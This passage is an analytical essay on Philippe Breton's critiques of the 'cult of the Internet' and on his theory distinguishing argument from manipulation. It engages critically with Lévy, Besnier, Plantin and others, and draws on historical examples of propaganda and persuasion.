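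Breton means the word "cult" fairly literally. The publisher's description of his book names the main sources as Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Zen Buddhism and the New Age, the loose spiritual movement that spread from the 1970s. Teilhard was a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who thought that human minds were gradually joining in a single layer of thought around the Earth. The Internet might look like the fulfilment of that idea. The description also lists American values, including Puritanism, the cult of youth and Manichaeism (the division of the world into good and evil).

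In the Asimov article, Breton connects the last of these with Wiener, who compared disorder to the devil. But Wiener used the comparison to make nearly the opposite point. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he distinguished the Manichaean devil, a cunning enemy who plays to win, from Saint Augustine's devil, who is only the absence of order, and said that scientists face Augustine's.

In *La société de l'information ou la religion de l'insignifiance*, the French philosopher Besnier (2002) accepts that there is something religious about the Internet, but describes it as a religion of connection, in which being in contact matters more than what anyone says. He also asks whether any of this concerns the people who build the technology. When he questioned specialists in artificial intelligence about their metaphysical ambitions, some replied that they had no idea what he was talking about and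 were only tinkering with machines to make work and daily life easier. Besnier takes the objection seriously, but thinks Breton has a good counterexample in Bill Joy, a leading software engineer who came to fear the dehumanised world he had helped to create.

### What happens to the social bond?

In the subtitle of *Le culte de l'Internet*, Breton asks whether the Internet threatens the social bond. His main illustration is Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), set on the planet Solaria, where people live alone on large estates, served by robots. They constantly "view" one another as three-dimensional images, and can even share a meal this way, but they find physical meetings disgusting. One of them cannot bear the thought of breathing air that somebody else has breathed out. Breton calls this a society with a lot of communication and very little meeting.

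Breton thinks the Solarians separate in order to end violence, since people who never meet cannot hit each other. He sees the same wish in American talk about the Internet, which tends to treat every conflict as an evil, whereas Europeans regard some conflict as part of living together. He calls the resulting way of life "desynchronising interactive individualism", in which each person controls when and in what form others are present. People still respond to each other, but they no longer share a time, a place or a project. Breton cites Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who looked forward to a newspaper that software would compile for a single reader. Breton says that reader would never come across anything unexpected.

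That was a good guess for 2000. His example from *The Road Ahead* (1995), Bill Gates's book about the future of information technology, is less convincing. Gates and a girlfriend in another city used to choose a film that was showing at the same time in both places and discuss it by mobile phone on the way there and back. This was hardly desynchronised, since they had to agree on a film and keep to a timetable. The calls also seem to have kept a long-distance relationship going.

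The society in the novel is also less peaceful than Breton described in Namur. As Grundy points out, a detective from Earth is on Solaria to investigate a murder, which someone committed by manipulating the robots' information. The murder supports Breton's case against the utopia, because it shows that people who are kept apart can still harm each other.

Breton doesn't say the technology caused all this. He accepts that individualism is much older than the computer, but thinks talk about the Internet speeds it up. In 2000 he also wrote that sociologists still had to measure the risks.

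In his *Introduction to Philippe Breton's The Culture of the Internet* (Litwin Books, 2011), Ronald Day considers the chapter on the social bond the high point of the book. He is especially struck by J. G. Ballard's story "The Intensive Care Unit", which Breton also uses, about a family who have only met on screen and who attack one another when they meet in person. Day thinks technologies bring out what people already want, so he looks for the cause in the paranoia and narcissism he associates with capitalism, a diagnosis that is as much his own as Breton's.

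Near the end, Day concedes that none of this deals with the "tremendous good" that networks can do for research, learning, distant friendships and communities, and says this is outside Breton's scope. The concession matters more than Day suggests, because distant friendships are part of the social bond, and anyone asking whether the Internet threatens that bond has to count them.

### Pierre Lévy's answer

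Breton's chief French opponent was the philosopher Pierre Lévy, who hoped that computer networks would let people pool their knowledge in what he called collective intelligence. In Besnier's summary, Lévy's cyberspace has no central command, takes its shape from its users' exchanges and remains open to everyone. Breton heard in such descriptions the old promise to reunite humanity. In Namur, he had already warned that communication without intermediaries would favour rumour. He gave the example of the Zapatista uprising in Mexico, when academics around the world received desperate messages about army massacres and alerted their governments. According to Breton, journalists who later reached the area found no trace of the massacres. One false alarm doesn't prove his case, since newspapers print false stories too, but his point about the value of people who check information still holds.

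Lévy (2025) returned to these questions, without mentioning Breton, in *Are social networks and AI responsible for our misfortunes?*, an interview about loneliness, social media and AI. He denies ever having argued that the Internet would create collective intelligence by itself. He says he described the best use people could make of it, as an ideal to guide action, not a forecast. This is a fair answer to the charge of naive prophecy, but it doesn't address Breton's objection to the ideal itself. In the same reply, Lévy says that the change of civilisation he predicted thirty years ago now seems obvious, so he was making forecasts as well.

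On the social bond, Lévy attributes loneliness mainly to older causes such as urbanisation and changes in the family, with the Internet as one factor among many. He remembers feeling lonely as a student in Paris in 1975, long before the Internet. He adds that people travel as much as ever, citing air passengers and traffic jams, although traffic jams don't show that people are meeting one another. He concedes that a life without any in-person company is unhealthy, that people control their aggression less well when the other person is not in front of them, and that the big platforms encourage addiction in order to sell advertising.

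Recent research on the causes of loneliness is closer to Lévy's view than to Breton's. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's Commission on Social Connection estimated that loneliness affects about one in six people worldwide. The causes it listed included digital technologies, poor health, low income, living alone and a lack of places to meet. This is compatible with Breton's worry, but it gives no reason to treat the Internet, or beliefs about the Internet, as the main cause. To test Breton's theory, researchers would also have to separate the effect of using networks from the effect of believing in them, which is harder than measuring time spent online.

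### The charge of anti-humanism

Breton's most serious accusation is against other researchers. In 2003 he complained of anti-humanism in the engineering work at the CNRS and in the cognitive sciences. He wrote that both carried this ideology, often unknowingly, and that cybernetics had supplied its theoretical basis. He had tried to make this point at the discipline's congress in Marseille in October 2002. Françoise Bernard, who introduced the proceedings, SFSIC's *Les recherches en information et communication et leurs perspectives* (2002), was more hopeful about the new grouping of information sciences and technologies, which she thought promised a new connection between engineering and the human sciences.

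The charge of anti-humanism is that these sciences leave out the person as someone with an inner life, who gives meaning to things and decides what to do. It doesn't imply cruelty. Wiener protested against Hiroshima and worried about what automation would do to workers. Besnier largely agrees with the charge. In his account, Wiener and his successors reduced thought to the brain and the brain to a logical machine. Later, the connectionists tried to explain meaning as something that arises when many simple units are linked together. Besnier thinks that such work prepared people to welcome the Internet as a place where individuals could be free of any inner life.

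A cognitive scientist could answer that the charge fits the behaviourists better. They dominated American psychology before the 1950s and refused to discuss what went on inside the head. Cognitive psychologists broke with them by studying memory, attention and mental images, which are all interior in the ordinary sense. Breton could rightly reply that a memory store is not a conscience, but psychologists can explain how memory works without denying that people have a conscience.

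Researchers can also treat a person as an information processor during an experiment without believing that a person is nothing else. The engineers who told Besnier that they were only tinkering made a similar defence. Breton can discount it because he says that people carry the ideology "unknowingly", and such people would naturally deny having one. To support the accusation, he would need cases in which the cybernetic picture of a human being led researchers to a wrong result, or led engineers to build something that treated people badly, but he gives none in the 2003 article.

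## How does Breton tell argument from manipulation?

Breton distinguishes argument from manipulation by whether the audience remains free to refuse the speaker's opinion. A speaker who argues gives people reasons and leaves them free to disagree, while one who manipulates gets them to accept the opinion by taking that freedom away, usually without their noticing. It is often hard to tell whether people are still free after a speaker has charmed, frightened or moved them.

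### Why bring back rhetoric?

Breton came to rhetoric through his criticism of cybernetics. In *Como convencer?*, an article for a Brazilian journal, Breton (2012) explains that people use speech to inform others of facts, to express what they feel, and to convince others of an opinion. Two doctors with the same information about a dying patient may still disagree about euthanasia. More information will not help them, because they disagree about what to do with it. Bade makes a similar complaint about information science, whose specialists, in his view, leave out debate, misunderstanding and domination.

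Breton thinks ancient teachers of rhetoric had already described most techniques for convincing people. Advertisers still use these techniques, sometimes without knowing where they come from. But they work under pressure for quick results and tend to forget the ethical part of rhetoric, Aristotle's rules about what a speaker should not do. Breton wanted to bring back both the techniques and the ethical rules.

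In their short history of theories of argument, published in 2000, Breton and Gauthier place this project in a tradition running from the Greeks to the twentieth-century revival of rhetoric. The Belgian philosopher Chaïm Perelman, a central figure in that revival, published a treatise on argumentation with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca in 1958. They described a middle ground between scientific proof and arbitrary belief, where people can give better or worse reasons without being able to prove anything. Breton takes from them his definition of argument as the techniques of speech that win or strengthen people's agreement with a claim.

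### From opinion to audience

In *L'argumentation dans la communication* (1996), Breton describes arguing as a path from an opinion, through a speaker and an argument, to an audience. Suppose a woman holds the opinion that her apartment building should have a bicycle shed. Because several of her neighbours have babies, she argues that bicycles in the hall block the way for prams. To convince pensioners of the same opinion, she would need a different argument. Breton therefore says that an argument, unlike the proof of a theorem, is never universal, and that a speaker should study the audience before thinking of any arguments.

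The speaker also has to start from something the audience already accepts, which Breton, following Perelman, calls a prior agreement. A defence lawyer may begin with the accused's unhappy childhood, since everyone agrees that childhood affects later behaviour, and then lead the jury to a milder view of the crime. Politicians who never go beyond the prior agreement only tell people what they already think, which Breton considers one of the strengths of demagogy.

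He sorts arguments into four families. The examples in the table are his own.

| Family | What the speaker relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Somebody the audience trusts | A Canadian television advertisement recommends a toothpaste as the brand that dentists use most themselves |
| Community | Beliefs and values the audience already holds | Roland Dumas, a former minister on trial, answers criticism of his private life with the Bible's line about casting the first stone |
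| Framing | A description that brings out some facts and plays down others | A newspaper reader calls parking spaces for disabled people useless because they are always empty |
| Analogy | A likeness between two situations | Managers tell staff who are losing their jobs that everyone is in the same boat, and a union representative replies that only first class got off the *Titanic* |

An argument from any family can fail. In the Bible story the accusers walk away, but Breton remarks that Dumas's judges stayed in their seats. An argument can also be bad without being manipulative. The newspaper reader reasoned that people disabled enough to qualify for the spaces can rarely drive, and forgot that they might be passengers. Other readers could see the reasoning and reject it, so they were free in Breton's sense.

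### What manipulation is

Breton's main book on the subject is *La parole manipulée* (1997). *Philippe Bretoni teose „La parole manipulée” sissejuhatuse ja esimese kahe peatüki tõlge* (Paasmäe, 2023), a master's thesis from Tartu, translates the introduction and first two chapters of an updated edition into Estonian. In these chapters, Breton defines manipulation as a violent and constraining act that deprives people of their freedom. The manipulator tries to leave the audience as little chance as possible to discuss or resist a message, and has to hide the method because people who recognised it would resist. Breton adds that manipulation always involves deception and some resistance to overcome, since nobody needs to manipulate people who already agree.

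Breton distinguishes two kinds of manipulation. Affective manipulation works through feelings, using seduction, fear or constant repetition. His example is a 1988 advertisement for Lajaunie liquorice sweets that featured a model's cleavage, which had nothing to do with liquorice. Cognitive manipulation gives people false or distorted material to reason with. During the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, for instance, the public heard that Iraqi soldiers had unplugged the incubators of premature babies in Kuwait. The story was false, but anyone who believed it could logically conclude that the war was just.

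The two kinds of manipulation often occur together. In 1958 a French colonel fighting the Algerian rebels used released prisoners to pass them letters that mixed true and false information. The rebel leaders already feared traitors, and within months they had tortured and killed nearly 2,000 innocent people on their own side. The letters were cognitive manipulation, but they would not have worked without that fear of traitors.

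The conference paper *The Enthymeme Between Persuasion And Argumentation* (2010) counts Breton among those who consider concealment of the speaker's aim the main element of manipulation, and adds that concealment works by obstructing free will. Loss of freedom is a better test than concealment, because someone who plans a surprise party also hides an aim but hardly manipulates anyone's opinions.

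Other scholars would rather drop the idea of manipulation. *Rhetoric, audience and "manipulation"* (2004) recommends that communication researchers instead examine in detail how speakers in the media argue. Breton agrees that people misuse the word "manipulation" when they apply it to opinions they dislike. But he rejects the view that modern audiences are too free and too clever to be fooled, since a trick that makes some people laugh may work on others. He also says that people are easiest to manipulate when they believe they are free. That may be true, but it means that an audience's sense of freedom can never count as evidence against him.

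Breton is inconsistent about how dangerous manipulation is. In *La parole manipulée* he presents it as a threat to democracy, but in his manual *Convaincre sans manipuler* (2008) he tells readers that it is not very effective and usually backfires. He might reply that manipulation works in the short run and does its damage later, but a propagandist trying to win an election only needs it to work until the vote.

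### Pleading outside the case

Breton uses a rule from Aristotle's *Rhetoric* to recognise manipulation. Aristotle reports that the law in many cities forbade speakers in court to talk about anything outside the case, and says that it is wrong to warp a judge by arousing anger or hatred. Breton illustrates the rule with a Greek story about a woman on trial for the cruel murder of her husband. Her defender had no arguments left, so he removed her dress and asked the jury how they could condemn such a beautiful woman. They acquitted her, although her beauty had no bearing on whether she was guilty. In the best-known version of the story, she is the courtesan Phryne and the charge is impiety.

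Breton applies the same rule to advertising. Showing a half-dressed woman beside a washing machine breaks the rule, because she is irrelevant to the case for buying the machine. The car-hire firm Avis followed it when it said that a company in second place tries harder, which is a plausible reason to expect good service.

The rule is useful because people can apply it without deciding who is right, but they must first agree on what the case is about. In Breton's own example, the accused's childhood is relevant to how severely the jury should punish him but not to whether he did it.

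#### Serbian forces and the Nazis

In 1999, during the Kosovo war, many French commentators equated Serbian forces with the Nazis. In a 2001 study of this comparison, Breton treats it as an amalgam, in which a speaker merges two things so that the audience transfers its feelings from one to the other. Here, justified horror at the Nazis takes the place of examining what Serbian troops had done. Breton makes the same complaint about a Texas congressman who called the American environmental agency a "gestapo", and about French campaigners who compared the expulsion of illegal immigrants to the deportation of the Jews.

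Yet analogy is one of Breton's four legitimate families of argument. A speaker could compare the expulsion of Kosovo Albanians with a wartime deportation in a specific respect, admit the differences and let the audience judge. That would be an argument, even if the comparison were poor. Simply equating the Serbs with the Nazis is worse because it also makes anyone who questions the war against them look like a collaborator.

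Something like this happened to the writer Régis Debray, who visited Kosovo and challenged the prevailing view. The philosopher Bernard-Henri Lévy (no relation to Breton's opponent Pierre Lévy) replied in *Le Monde* that Debray was not Drieu, a French author who had collaborated with the German occupiers, and that Belgrade was not Berlin, but that "in a certain way" it had come to that. Lévy introduced the comparison by denying it, then partly confirmed it. However, Breton says that Debray's critics were demanding his "suicide", while in the passage Breton quotes, Lévy regrets what he saw as the suicide of an intellectual. This distortion is small, but awkward because Breton objects to distortion in others.

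#### Tobacco

Breton's other main example begins in 1950, when tobacco sales were falling and the public was learning that smoking was harmful. In Paasmäe's translation, the tobacco companies hire experts in motivation and launch a campaign that makes many people want to smoke. Breton adds that specialists date the cancer epidemic from this period. But lung cancer was already rising sharply before 1950, which was why researchers had begun to look for a cause, so the campaign may have prolonged the epidemic but did not start it.

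In the 2003 article on commitment, Breton says that tobacco companies turned to manipulation because there are no good reasons to smoke, which left advertisers with no arguments to make. That goes too far, because many smokers enjoy smoking, and pleasure is a reason, though a weak one beside the risk of cancer. An advertiser could honestly say that a cigarette is pleasant and may kill you. But the companies could not have sold as many cigarettes if they had told the whole truth.

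### Can someone argue for an antidemocratic idea?

Breton insists that researchers can judge the means of persuasion separately from the ends. Good causes do not excuse bad methods, and people are less careful about methods when they think a cause is just. He therefore accepts that his analysis of the Front National's speeches also applies to much of what the far left, the Greens and the anti-globalisation movement say. But he thinks these groups contradict their own values when they manipulate, whereas the Front National does not.

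In the same 2003 article, though, he says that nobody can argue for antidemocratic ideas. He adds that if he had to train far-right activists in argument, the training would be useless to them, except perhaps to make them think about their cause. He approves of the slogan "racism is not an opinion" for this reason, and offers tobacco as an analogy.

As they stand, these two positions are incompatible, because if ends and means are separate, one cannot know from an idea alone that every defence of it will be manipulative. Plato's *Republic* also contains a famous counterexample, an argument by analogy against democracy that readers have been free to reject for more than two thousand years. Plato compares a democratic city to a ship whose sailors quarrel over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate.

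Breton's discussion of racism in *La parole manipulée* suggests a more modest claim. He separates the racist's conviction from the "scientific proofs" offered for it. He considers the proofs manipulation because he thinks no far-right leader can really believe that racism has a scientific basis. But people do sincerely believe false theories, and many educated Europeans once believed this one. A sincere racist who repeats bad science is wrong and may do great harm, but is not lying.

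A better defence starts from Breton's view that people who argue treat each other's points of view as having equal standing. Someone who tries to convince a person while denying that this person deserves an equal hearing therefore contradicts himself. This argument works quite well against a racist addressing the people he despises, but not against one addressing his friends. So Breton can keep his separation of means and ends if he says that racists usually manipulate, and shows it case by case, but not if he says that they must.

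### Are appeals to feeling always manipulative?

In 1996 Breton wrote that reasoning should dominate in an argument and that the speaker should play down appeals to feeling. Benoît (1998), in *La « manipulation » dans la communication*, replied that nobody can separate reasoning from appeals to feeling in this way. One of Breton's examples of framing is Tom Sawyer, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who has to paint a fence and convinces his friends that it is a treat. Benoît points out that Tom succeeds at least as much through the impression he gives as through what he says, and that it is impossible to tell which dominates.

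The example is worse for Breton than Benoît suggests. In Benoît's summary, Breton requires speakers to share the opinion they defend. Tom does not think painting a fence is a treat, and he hides his aim, so he is a manipulator by Breton's standard.

Benoît also claims that "one cannot not manipulate", since everything we do around other people affects them. Breton later called this kind of objection the weakest, because it admits that manipulation exists. Benoît undermines his own claim when he describes fraud and disinformation as always illegitimate, because he then has to distinguish honest from dishonest influence, just as Breton does.

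His example of the door-to-door salesman is harder to answer. The salesman first gets himself invited in, and the customer concludes from having let him in that he must have something interesting to offer. The salesman has not lied or aroused any strong feeling. Breton could call this manipulation because the customer does not notice the method, but it does not fit either of his two kinds of manipulation well.

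Christian Plantin, a French linguist who studies argument, has a different objection. In his online dictionary at the Lyon laboratory ICAR, he observes that people argue about which emotion is appropriate. When a leader dies, one person may mourn the father of the nation while another rejoices at the death of a tyrant. Someone who is not afraid of bears may be told that he should be. These exchanges make sense only if there can be good reasons for a feeling. According to a 2022 review in La Vie des idées, Clément Viktorovitch takes a similar view in a book on rhetoric. He thinks that effective argument combines reason with emotion, but that emotion can also be used to manipulate.

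Ruth Amossy, who studies argument in Tel Aviv, has defended even angry polemic, arguing that it lets people who will never agree keep sharing a public space. Her view conflicts with Breton's, which tends to associate argument with gentleness and manipulation with violence. An angry speaker may be fully open about what she wants and why.

Breton's best reply is in his own account of Robert Badinter, the lawyer who later, as justice minister, abolished the death penalty in France. Badinter told a jury that the guillotine cut a living man in two, and that they had to decide whether to do this to the young man in front of them. He wanted them to feel horror, and they spared his client. Breton admires the speech and treats it as argument. He is right, because the horror concerned exactly what the jury had to decide. Aristotle's rule that a speaker may arouse as much feeling as the case itself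 justifies therefore works better than the demand that reasoning should dominate.

### The workshops and the risks

Breton applied his theory in the 2002 civic workshops on talking with Front National voters. He thought he differed from the ancient teachers of rhetoric in one way, which was that his training would be useless to the far right. If he was wrong about that, as Plato's ship analogy suggests, then he did not differ from them in this way.

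The workshops raise another difficulty. According to an entry in Plantin's dictionary (ICAR, 2024), refuting a claim can strengthen it by turning it into a question with two sides. The historian Pierre Vidal-Naquet faced this problem when he wrote about Holocaust deniers. But Plantin adds that leaving a claim unanswered strengthens it even more. Breton's pupils ran less of a risk than Vidal-Naquet because they spoke privately with voters they knew or met, which gave nobody a public platform. Breton does not report whether any of the voters changed their minds.

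He discusses the workshops as part of a wider argument that commitment always involves risk. His model is Émile Zola, whose open letter in defence of Captain Dreyfus earned him a prison sentence and exile. For researchers Breton describes three kinds of risk:

- Inside their discipline, they may propose a new idea that their colleagues reject, or make enemies by defending the discipline against outside ideology.
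- In public debate, they may find that their expertise also counts against their own side, as Breton's analysis of the Front National does against the left.
- As ordinary citizens, they may damage their reputation by doing badly at something outside their field.

### Speech, democracy and refusal

In *Éloge de la parole* (2003), Breton defends speech as what makes people human. He returns to the idea in the chapters Paasmäe translated, arguing that animals and machines can inform but only humans can convince, and that Greek democracy made speech an alternative to violence. His contrast between humans and the rest is too sharp, since some birds fake a broken wing to lure predators away from the nest, and chatbots now change people's minds in conversation. His point about democracy does not depend on that contrast, because citizens who can persuade one another have less need to use force.

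*L'incompétence démocratique* (2006) is about citizens who lack the skills to argue. According to Stein (*Philippe Breton, L'incompétence démocratique*, 2007), Breton had several hundred people debate under strict rules, with timed speeches and no differences of rank. Many were afraid to speak in public, could not enter into an argument that was not their own, or fell back on tricks, aggression or easy agreement. Stein finds the diagnosis convincing but considers the remedies, which include debating contests in schools, weak. Some of the fear may have come from the unfamiliar setting and the timed speeches.

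Breton demands that every audience be free to refuse, and this freedom is the subject of *Les refusants* (2009). He asks how the few people who refuse when they are expected to become executioners manage to do so. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion at Józefów in Poland offered to excuse older men who did not feel able to shoot the town's Jews, and only about a dozen of some five hundred stepped forward.
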